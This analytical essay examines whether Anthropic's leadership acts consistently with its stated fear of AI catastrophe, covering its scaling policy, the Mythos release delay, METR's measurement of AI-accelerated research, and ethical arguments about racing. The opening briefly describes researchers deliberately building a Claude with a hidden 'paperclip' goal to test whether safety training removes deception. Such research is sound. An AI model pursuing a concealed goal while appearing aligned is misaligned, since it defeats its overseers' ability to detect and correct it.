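
### What the founders set out to do

Anthropic's seven founders all worked at OpenAI before they started the company in 2021. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity*, they wanted a company that put safety first from the beginning. They thought that theory and white papers would not be enough and that someone had to study the most advanced models, so Anthropic would build them. In 2023 Vox watched Evan Hubinger's team plan a version of Claude with a secret goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. The researchers wanted to know whether ordinary safety training would remove the deception, and they needed a model capable of deceiving them to find out.

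Altman's 2015 email gave a different reason for building AI, that someone other than Google should get there first. A lab that needs frontier models for research has no obvious need to be first, or even to sell them. Anthropic seemed to accept this at the start. In its March 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress. It had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research until the gap with publicly available models had shrunk. Amodei later told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the release by roughly six months because it was not sure how safe the new technology was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Claude reached the public, so the delay probably put Anthropic at a large commercial disadvantage.

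Anthropic was less restrained with investors. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Amodei now writes that the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But a leader who believed the 2023 prediction had a strong reason to rush, and so did any rival who read about it.

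*Core Views* also described three possible worlds. In the optimistic one, existing methods are mostly enough to make advanced AI safe. In the intermediate one, catastrophe is a real possibility, but enough scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can make advanced AI safe, and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and warn governments and others so they could stop dangerous systems. The company said that signs of the pessimistic world might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should act on the assumption that it might be in that world until it had good evidence otherwise.

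In 2023 Anthropic needed evidence before it would relax about safety. Amodei's position in November 2026 reverses that burden of proof. He believes AI can be built safely and says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, which means the company now needs evidence before it would worry. He may have gathered a lot of reassuring evidence since 2023, but he does not set it out in the essay.

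### The promise to pause

Anthropic turned its general views into a stopping rule in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on the levels laboratories use for dangerous germs, and listed the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models advanced faster than it could put the safeguards in place. The promise applied regardless of what rivals did, except in an emergency such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe.

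The policy affected what the company did. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But eight days earlier, it had revised the policy so that level 3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced the promise to pause. Anthropic would now delay development over inadequate safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It also began publishing regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic said it made the change because its thresholds had proved hard to judge, governments had been slow to act, and one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. It also argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the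 pace and the world could become less safe. Jared Kaplan, one of the founders, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models.

The new rule is closer to the logic of marginal risk than the old one. The 2023 promise depended on own-system risk, and a lab that builds because its rivals are careless must also ask what they would do while it waited. But whether the lab is ahead is only part of that question. Take the lab from the first worked example, which has a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system. Its rivals' risk is 30 percent, and its influence on them adds 3 points on balance. This lab lowers the total risk only while the risk from its own system is below 21 percent. Suppose its safeguards fall behind and its own risk rises to 25 percent. The total if it builds is then

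$$0.25 \times 25\% + 0.75 \times 33\% = 31\%,$$

which is higher than the 30 percent if it stays out. The lab should stop even if its rivals are level with it. Under a rule like version 3.0, it would not have to.

The reasons for the change also weaken the original case for building. Anthropic had hoped its policy would push others to act. It credits the policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar ones, but both have since weakened their pledges to pause, and governments did not adopt the binding rules it wanted. In the same worked example, with the lab's own risk back at 20 percent, copying by rivals was worth 1 point and the lab lowered the total risk by a quarter of a point. Without that copying, it raises the total risk by half a point. A company that gives up a promise because others did not follow should also lower its estimate of how much good its example does.

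The timing also counts against Anthropic in the test of stopping conditions. Amodei has since said that the company had trained a model of its powerful Mythos class by February 2026, the month it dropped the promise. In its favour, Anthropic then kept that model from the public for about four months, which is roughly what the old policy would have required if the safeguards were not ready. Nothing public suggests that it paused training.

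Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely does not depend on whether Anthropic has a lead over its rivals. It is compatible with version 3.0 because the two cover different discoveries. Anthropic could conclude that its latest model was unsafe, still believe that a safe one was possible, and carry on because its rivals were close behind. Only a belief that nobody could build AI safely would trigger the promise in the essay, and it is hard to see what experiment could prove that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found no explanation in the essay for why Amodei believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks he would notice and stop if it could not.

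### A pause that everyone joins

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on how much its models were speeding up its own research. It called for a verifiable way to slow or pause AI development, and argued that one company pausing alone would achieve much less. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, describes Anthropic's pledge that month to slow down if every rival did the same. The author thought Anthropic would never have to keep it, because at least one rival would always refuse.

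"Much less" is a weaker claim than the one behind version 3.0. If pausing alone would lower the risk only a little, a company that cared only about preventing catastrophe should still pause. To justify continuing, Anthropic needs to make the stronger claim that pausing alone would make the world more dangerous, or say that it also values something else.

Amodei does value something else. In the November essay he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. An agreement that included China and had working inspections would address only the first reason. Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say outright whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters, and suspects the answer is no.

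The June report and the November essay don't contradict each other, since someone can want a train to have an emergency brake without wanting to pull it today. Amodei's remark in Davos that a slower pace would be better also fits, because he distinguishes slowing from stopping. He also says openly that he wants the cures AI could bring, and recalls in the September essay that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. An observer should conclude that rivals are only part of his reason for building AI, and that the public still does not know how much extra risk he would accept for the benefits.

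### Holding back Mythos

Amodei has said that Anthropic's commercial lead lets it be more careful. In October 2026 he had to defend this claim publicly after Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, posted nine complaints about the company. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026), a Chinese news report, they included orders for about $500 billion of computing power, a secret chip design team, Claude's growing role in building its successors, and quiet changes to safety commitments. Calvin wrote that if OpenAI had done all this, Anthropic's employees would call it proof of greed.

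Most of these complaints are weak evidence of whether Anthropic's leaders really fear AI catastrophe, since a leader who did would race too. The changes to safety commitments are better evidence, because a leader who was only pretending would have more reason to make them.

Amodei answered with nine decisions that, he said, had lost the company money or time. One was turning away firms under Chinese control (Constantin, 2026, *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top*). The most striking was delaying the release of Mythos. Anthropic had the model in February but gave it only to selected partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in their software. Anthropic opened this class of model to the public in June, once it had safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that by waiting, the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model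 lead".

Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic announced in April that it would restrict the model, and that large companies worked with it. *Claude Mythos*, by thezvi, acknowledges taking Anthropic's word for the danger, but argues that a false claim would have quickly backfired because so many security firms were involved. Only Amodei's account supports the training date and the size of the lost lead.

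Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold Mythos back. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision. In the same weeks, Anthropic stopped its subscriptions from working with some outside tools, and its service had frequent outages. A company that cannot serve everyone has reason to serve its most valuable customers first. A release would also have exposed Anthropic to lawsuits and political anger if criminals had used Mythos to break into hospitals. If 80 percent of sincere leaders and 40 percent of pretenders would have held the model back, the likelihood ratio is 2, which raises an observer's probability that the leaders are sincere from 50 to 67 percent.

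More important, Anthropic kept using Mythos itself. The Decoder reported that in March 2026, while the public had no access, Anthropic surveyed 130 employees about an early version. Their median estimate was a fourfold increase in their output, though the company thought the real gain was somewhat lower. So the delay did not slow the work on the next models. Amodei gave up a lead in products but may have kept or extended his lead in research. The delay was sensible for a company that mostly feared cyberattacks that spring, but it is weaker evidence of a fear of losing control of AI, a risk that grows with research speed.

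### The measures of November 2026

In the September essay Amodei argued that AI research had been accelerating drastically since about the summer, and that Anthropic should respond as if the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face had happened to Anthropic. On 30 November he announced steps the company would take alone. It would delay the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would use the time to improve its alignment work and protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. For 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

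*Same Song, New Ticker* gives the sharpest version of the complaint that nobody can check the delay. Outsiders never saw the original November date, they will not see when pretraining begins, and Anthropic alone decides when it has done enough safety work. The company had also already disclosed the delay in its 26 October share prospectus, where it told investors that it had recently decided to put off pretraining a new model for more than a month to protect its weights.

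The earlier disclosure makes the delay more believable, as the essay's author partly concedes. He accepts that Anthropic moved something, since a company that lies in a prospectus faces legal penalties. But guarding the weights also protects the company's most valuable property, so a company that only pretended to fear catastrophe would take some care over them too, especially just before selling shares.

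He also points out that Anthropic has published each of its warnings close to a product launch or a financing event. The September essay appeared ten days before Claude Opus 5.5, and the November one eleven days after the listing. The timing proves less than it seems to, because Anthropic launched something or raised money roughly every three weeks in the autumn of 2026. At that rate, any day falls within about ten days of such an event, so an essay published at random would also have looked well timed.

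The 14-day wait drew even harsher criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, supposes that humanity is six generations of Claude away from losing control and that nothing at all happens during each wait. The waits would then gain 84 days in total (6 × 14). He thinks Amodei should abandon the project instead.

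Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. On Häggström's generous assumptions, that would provide 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. This is in the lower half of the "extra year or two" that he thought so valuable in the September essay. The voluntary wait provides less than three months.

The true effect is probably smaller still, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. METR has found that Anthropic's progress is about twice as fast as before and that AI provides roughly 80 percent of the increase. If the old pace is 1, the present pace of 2 includes 0.8 from AI. If each new model adds 0.2 and a new one arrives every six weeks, a 14-day wait keeps the newest model out of use for a third of the time and lowers the average pace by 0.2 ÷ 3, or about 0.07.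 Anthropic's research would slow by around 3 percent.

| Waiting period | Average loss of pace | Slowdown | Progress forgone in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.07 | 3% | About 12 days |
| 60 days | 0.29 | 14% | About 52 days |
| 90 days | 0.43 | 21% | About 78 days |

The 0.2 is a guess, but the slowdown is proportional to the wait whatever the figure is. On this estimate, the voluntary measure slows Anthropic so little that a company only pretending to fear catastrophe could easily adopt it.

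A sincere leader might still choose 14 days. Amodei describes the wait as an experiment and a first small step toward the legal limit. If Anthropic alone waited 90 days, its rivals could overtake it, and the risk would fall only if its careful use of the time was worth more than its lost influence. Häggström rejects this reasoning because he thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. His principle is persuasive if Anthropic's work raises the risk, which Amodei disputes. But it exposes a gap in Amodei's case, because he has not explained why two weeks is the most Anthropic can safely give up. If the company is months ahead, it could wait 30 days and lose nothing important.

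The rule also lets the company use a new model at once for research on alignment, security and safety, which makes sense because such research is the purpose of waiting. But making a model more reliable is often hard to distinguish from making it more capable, and Anthropic decides which is which. Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge such cases. A published log of what the newest model worked on during its first 14 days would let others check Anthropic's decisions.

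### The laws Anthropic has asked for

Anthropic has a better record on binding rules than its main rivals, though its handling of California's SB 1047 in 2024 was awkward. It asked for changes to the bill, and after legislators made many of them, it told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. In 2025 it endorsed SB 53, the state's law on transparency for frontier developers, and Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

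In June 2026, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Tolkien's slow-speaking tree Treebeard. Anthropic proposed a federal law alongside it. According to The Decoder, the law would require developers to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator, and a rating and assignment system would help choose one so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient. The government could block risky models, and under the proposal Congress would override state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

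In October Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a bill under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents, which critics said included parts of SB 53. Two days later a member of Anthropic's policy staff said the company would change the language on state laws.

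The draft was clearly weaker than the June proposal, and lobbying counts for more than essays. An innocent explanation is that the President had rejected guardrails on AI, and Anthropic wrote what it thought this Congress might pass. A weak law can be better than none, but it would be worse than none if it cancelled stronger state laws, and Anthropic had made that argument in public.

Amodei's November essay went the other way again. He proposed a federal law that would set a minimum but let states go further, and that would not protect companies from lawsuits if they complied. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic harshly, strongly agreed with both points. But he doubted that required risk reports and tests would constrain companies, since a company could write documents just to satisfy the letter of the law.

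The waiting period is the most revealing part of the plan because it would burden the leading labs most, including Anthropic. Amodei's support for it is therefore good evidence that he is sincere, and the evidence will be stronger if Anthropic backs a specific bill that includes it. So far Amodei has not named a sponsor or bill text for it.

### What METR found inside the company

METR has examined Anthropic several times. In May 2026 it published an outside review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research (METR, 2026). The review had two versions, and the second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make to the report.

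On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. The six can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, apart from customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute. Other evaluators get weaker terms. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

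These terms are unusually open, but they followed a dispute. Reuters had reported the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more flexible. Anthropic also chooses who gets access. Mowshowitz concluded that the promise of employee-like access had not been fully kept.

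The arrangement also bears on the founders' argument that safety researchers needed to work where people build the most advanced models. METR's staff now do some of that work without building such models themselves. They depend on a lab that does, but the more access evaluators get, the less a safety-minded group needs its own frontier model to study one.

METR's most important finding came from a separate project, in which its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of test results, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95 percent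 confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

METR treated some of the evidence as very weak. In informal Slack polls, employees guessed that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but they had given the question little thought, and a speedup for individuals does not mean an equal speedup for the whole company. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real progress. The period used for comparison may also have been unusually slow.

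The result broadly confirms what Anthropic had already published. The company's technical document for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 5.5, reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three such models finished training between July and October, so anyone who judged the company's progress by its products would have underestimated it.

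Readers cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and risked giving others a roadmap for going faster. A company should want to keep such a roadmap secret whether it takes the acceleration effect seriously or wants to protect its trade secrets, so the redactions do not help readers tell which motive Anthropic had.

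The publication is weaker evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than it may seem. Anthropic let outsiders announce an alarming result two weeks before it sold shares to the public, but investors may have seen the result as excellent news, because it meant the company's products were improving twice as fast as before. The announcement was less of a risk for Anthropic than it would have been for a company whose shareholders feared fast progress.

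METR's finding also doesn't show that Amodei's call to slow down was empty. Its researchers finished in October, before the voluntary measures began in November, and most of the acceleration came before he made the call. Repeating the measurement in a year would be a much better test. If Anthropic's pace is still increasing then, the measures will have been too weak to matter, whatever Amodei intended.

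METR's findings may also show that Anthropic has crossed its own Responsible Scaling Policy's threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes a post by METR's Ajeya Cotra saying that it looked to her as if Anthropic had already crossed it. McCandlish replied to METR's report by promising Anthropic's own analysis of where it stands against the policy. He can point to METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but Anthropic both wrote the threshold and decides whether it has crossed it.

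### The prospectus and the share sale

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. It also warned that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. In that case, the race to the top would have failed. This warning may be only lawyers' caution, like the prospectus's warnings of catastrophe, so it does not show that Amodei privately doubts his theory.

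Anthropic's business plan is more informative than its warnings. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to use its models to improve their successors, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Amodei calls the extreme version, in which models build their successors without human understanding, dangerous and ill-advised. The two positions are consistent only if Anthropic can take this plan a long way and still stop before that extreme. Many of the investors who have funded the plan will not want to stop. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to fund a race to more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

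The filing also shows what a pause would cost. Anthropic has agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. That averages $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was running at about $67 billion a year, so slower growth could hurt the company badly.

But Anthropic also had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before it raised $81 billion in the share sale. The June sum alone would pay those bills for two to three years without any revenue, and Anthropic would still be selling its existing models if it paused training. It can therefore afford a pause of some months. It would risk losing ground to rivals, which Amodei says he is sometimes willing to accept.

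The founders could not easily blame shareholders for a failure to slow down. A special share gives the founders 50.1 percent of the votes on ordinary matters, however many shares the public buys. Since the listing on 19 November, they have been able to slow the company down even if every other investor objects. The same voting power would make it hard for outsiders to force them to stop. A trust meant to protect the public interest elects most of the directors, but Mowshowitz reads the rules as letting the founders and employees together overrule it.

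### Which rival Anthropic is racing

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it was not careful enough. OpenAI's safety grade is now only about a third of a letter below Anthropic's. OpenAI has also promised to match the embedded evaluators, and it proposed shared limits on superintelligence on the day of Amodei's November essay. If Amodei's race to the top is working, OpenAI's improvement is part of the evidence, and Anthropic has less reason to compete with it than in 2021.

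In the November essay Amodei names another rival, authoritarian states, which he says must not build AI first. As Mowshowitz summarises the essay, Amodei still thinks that America's lead is big enough to allow reasonable precautions and that there are other ways to slow China down, such as restricting its access to chips. This fits a policy of pacing, but it does not explain why Anthropic in particular has to build. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China. Fear of China is a reason for some American company to stay in front, but Anthropic can justify its own place in the race only by being more careful than the other American labs or by making them more careful.

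Xi's government and OpenAI could still turn out to be dangerous builders, and xAI has a failing grade. Amodei could reasonably say that enough careless rivals remain. He has not said which of them would have to fall behind, or by how much, before Anthropic would slow down further. He also has not published an estimate of how much Anthropic has sped up any of them.

| Test | Anthropic's result | What rests only on the company's word | Innocent explanation for what is missing |
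|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a joint stop | Partly passed: called for a pause mechanism that others could verify, but Amodei calls a pause undesirable as well as infeasible | That it would slow down if every rival did | He wants the benefits and thinks that safe AI is possible |
| Backing binding rules and verification | Mostly passed: endorsed SB 53 and gave METR wide access; the draft bill of October counts against it | That it is changing the draft's language on state laws | A stronger bill might not pass Congress |
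| Spending a lead on caution | Partly passed: held Mythos back from the public but used it internally; delayed pretraining; waits 14 days | The original pretraining date, the lead lost over Mythos, and whether it keeps to the 14 days | Its technical lead may be only a few weeks |
| Naming in advance what would make it stop | Failed since February 2026: the old promise is gone, and the new one needs a significant lead | That it would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely | The old thresholds were hard to judge |
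| Reacting to the less careful rival | Not passed: OpenAI has become more careful, and Amodei has not said what that changes | That Anthropic's example caused the improvement | xAI and Chinese developers remain |
| Tracking whether it sped up the race | Partly passed: let METR measure its own acceleration, but has published no estimate of its effect on rivals | The evidence that it redacted | Publishing the causes might speed others up |

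## Why a consistent leader may still be wrong to build

A leader could pass every test of consistency and still be wrong to build AI. His belief that his company lowers the risk might be false, or it might be true but not enough to justify building it. Philosophers have debated the second possibility for fifty years, mostly through cases about weapons scientists and arms dealers, who also argue that someone else would do the work anyway.

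If an equally careful company would replace a lab that stopped building, the lab's marginal risk is zero, and its leader can say only that building makes no difference. This is an excuse, because he grants that the activity is bad but denies that his part in it matters. A leader whose company lowers the risk can offer a justification, which is that building makes things better. Some objections defeat the excuse but not the justification.

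### George and Jim

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with J. J. C. Smart, Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health who cannot find work. His wife supports the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the laboratory will continue even if George refuses, and that the job would then go to another chemist who would pursue the research with more zeal.

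A utilitarian, who judges actions by how much good they produce overall, would tell George to accept. Williams thinks this is wrong because it treats George as equally responsible for what he does and for what he fails to prevent. What George must do with his own life then depends on the other chemist's enthusiasm for weapons. George's opposition to weapons may be one of the commitments that make him who he is, and Williams sees asking him to drop it whenever that would produce more good as an attack on his integrity.

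George's colleague claims that George would make things better by taking the job, since the other candidate would work faster. Williams's objection therefore applies even if taking part lowers the total risk. But it applies only to people who oppose the work. A chief executive whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe by building it doesn't betray himself by building it, even if he harms others.

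There is also only one job, so George keeps the keener chemist out by taking it. Founding a new AI lab keeps nobody out, because the keener researcher works for a rival instead. George's choice is much more like a researcher's decision about a job offer from a frontier lab than a founder's decision to start one.

In Williams's other example, a botanist named Jim wanders into a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim kills one himself. Here Williams thinks the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should accept, though he denies that this is obvious.

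Even with so many lives at stake, a lab that lowers the overall risk may cause almost as much risk as it prevents, whereas Jim causes one death to prevent twenty. The lab in the first worked example has a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system and a 20 percent risk of catastrophe if it does, so it causes 5 percentage points of risk itself. Its presence cuts the risk from its rivals from 30 points to 24.75, so it prevents 5.25. This is as if the captain held 21 captives and would free one if Jim shot the other twenty.

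Anyone who counts only deaths should accept that offer, but many people who would shoot in the original story would refuse. The lab that is three times safer than its rivals and has an even chance of being first is easier to defend, because it causes 5 points of risk and prevents 13.5. The comparison is too harsh on the lab, since nobody there intends the deaths. Still, anyone who sees a moral difference between causing harm and failing to prevent it needs to know both the risk the lab itself creates and the marginal risk.

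### Glover on making no difference

Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, examined the excuse in his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (published in Polish in the journal *Etyka* as *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003). He pointed out that if the excuse works for a weapons scientist, it also works for a hired killer or a gas chamber guard, since someone else can always be found for such jobs. Yet he thought it was hard to refute for anyone who, like him, thinks consequences are what matter.

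Glover first rejects the claim that one's own share of a harm is too small to count. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, and each steals one person's plate of 100 beans. The next week they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from every plate. Nobody notices the loss of a single bean, so each bandit says he has harmed no one, but the villagers are just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total harm. By the same reasoning, a lab cannot dismiss a quarter of a percentage point of extinction risk as negligible, because that is 20 million deaths on average in a population of 8 billion.

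Glover took more seriously the claim that someone else would do the same thing. He thought that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't answer it, because a country that disarmed on those grounds while its enemies kept their weapons might be destroyed. He looked instead at side effects. A scientist who refuses weapons work can do something useful instead, and a refusal on principle makes the work a little less respectable. A scientist who accepts the work while privately disapproving of it may get used to deceiving people and lose respect for himself. But Glover admitted that such effects don't always settle the matter, and that an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects might be right to take the job.

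The head of a frontier lab is prominent and has other career options, so side effects count heavily against a lab whose marginal risk is near zero. If an honest estimate of the marginal risk is negative, that estimate already includes these effects, except for the other good the founders might have done with their time. On Glover's view, the leader may then build unless he could have reduced the risk more in some other way.

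### Selling arms before someone else does

Glover's other example was Britain's arms sales to South Africa. Sellers were partly right that others would step in. After Britain restricted its sales in 1964, France became South Africa's main foreign supplier. In 1977 the United Nations Security Council imposed a compulsory arms embargo on South Africa. South Africa expanded its own arms industry in response, so even an international embargo did not end the supply.

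Modern arms sellers often claim, as Amodei does about AI, that rivals would not only replace them but also take less care. In October 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped supplying arms to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen, other Western countries with fewer scruples would quickly take over. In 2019 the Court of Appeal in London ruled that ministers had acted unlawfully by licensing these sales without assessing whether earlier Saudi-led air strikes had broken humanitarian law. A seller who claims to be more careful than his rivals should at least have made that assessment.

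Critics of arms sales argue that a seller shares responsibility for what the buyer foreseeably does, even if another seller would have supplied the weapons. This argument is less convincing against a seller whose conditions of sale prevent some atrocities, although he still arms someone he expects to commit others. Most AI companies do not knowingly supply anyone who wants a catastrophe, so the charge of complicity applies less well to them, unless they sell to a government they expect to abuse the technology.

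The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires governments to assess the risk that their arms exports will be used for serious violations. It has no exception for cases where another country would sell instead. This makes practical sense, since every seller would claim one. For the same reason, lawmakers can reject "someone else would build it anyway" as a legal defence for AI companies, even if it is sometimes true.

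### What the labs do together

Derek Parfit discussed a related case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the man would have died anyway. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong, even if it harms nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group that could have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently.

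On this view, a lab whose marginal risk is near zero is still at fault if all the labs together could have avoided the danger. So are the three labs that each lower the risk by building but together add to it. But either gunman could lower his gun without making anything worse, whereas one of those labs would raise the risk by stopping alone. It would be strange to tell that lab to stop regardless of what the others do, but it can reasonably be blamed for doing too little to bring about a joint stop.

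Parfit later decided that he had been wrong to think anyone needs to appeal to what people do together. Kagan (2011) reaches a similar result another way. He considers acts that have terrible results when many people perform them, although no single act seems to matter. He argues that some act must trigger the harm, and since nobody knows which one, each person risks causing it. A lab likewise cannot know whether its offer to stop would be the one that persuaded the others.

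Fairness matters here too. Glover thought it was unfair to stop helping push a stalled car, because the others then have to push harder, but he didn't think it was unfair to stay home on election day, because that makes voting no harder for anyone else. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on his essay, objects that unfairness can be wrong even if it burdens no one. Labs don't need to settle that dispute, because a lab that keeps going at full speed while its rivals slow down does burden them, by making their restraint harder to keep up.

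### Helping to make the premise true

Williams acknowledges that examples like Jim's leave out how the person got into the situation. Jim arrived by accident, but the heads of the AI companies did not. Several of Anthropic's founders helped to build GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that led much of the industry to train ever larger ones. Someone who helped to start a fire should still help to put it out, and he may be the best person to do it, but he can't cite the fire as though he had no part in it. This objection holds even if the company's marginal risk is negative, because marginal risk measures only what the company's next choice would change.

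The premise that AI is coming regardless also spreads by being repeated. Glover described spirals, such as a run on a currency, in which each person who sells gives others a reason to sell. Similarly, each lab that announces the premise gives its rivals and their investors another reason to believe it. According to the record on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians that company heads are desperate for something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe it is possible. That belief will become true if enough of them hold it.

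A leader can build without adding to this by saying that his rivals are choosing to race and could choose otherwise. Williams remarks that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. A lab that says its rivals have left it no choice is lying in the same way.

### People who never agreed

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) makes the most direct case against the companies. He asks readers to imagine a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the 8 billion people whose lives he may be risking.

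Häggström borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest extinction risk a person would accept in exchange for AI. Aaronson's figure is 2 percent. But if each new model from each company were allowed a 2 percent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Häggström puts the present risk well into double digits and wants developers to prove it is small. Since they can't, he calls what they are doing "morally impermissible".

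The taxi comparison has the same weakness as the Boeing one, because the passengers are safe if the driver waits. Häggström considers the reply that others would build AI anyway, but says that this explains the companies' behaviour without excusing it. He compares them to players who always defect in a prisoner's dilemma. That comparison fits a lab that races for profit and adds to the danger, but not one whose participation lowers the overall risk, because defecting leaves the other players worse off.

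His argument about consent is stronger. He accepts that giving every person a veto would block almost any large project, so he asks for democratic consent from well-informed voters. In his 2026 follow-up, *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population and accuses Amodei of seeing himself as a kind of superhero.

Consent matters even when an action lowers the risk. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient to save his life, but not on a conscious patient who refuses. The captives in Jim's story consent, since they are begging him to accept. Nobody knows whether the public would consent to a careful lab building AI. The polls that Häggström cites show support for slowing everyone down, but they don't measure whether people want one lab to drop out while the others continue. No institution could hold the worldwide vote he wants, and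 a lab that waited for one would leave AI development to rivals who did not wait. The lab can still support laws that would let the public slow or stop it, and obey them.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar view. He thinks Amodei is sincere, but that the AI industry should still not set its own limits. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them, and that evaluators without government backing will end up depending on the company they inspect.

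### The price of clean hands

A careful lab's strongest reply is that refusing to build may protect the leader's conscience while leaving everyone else worse off. Glover discusses this as the Solzhenitsyn principle, named after the Russian novelist's declaration that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover admired people who live by the principle, but he distinguished admiring someone's character from thinking he acted rightly, and he thought a person can value his own purity too highly.

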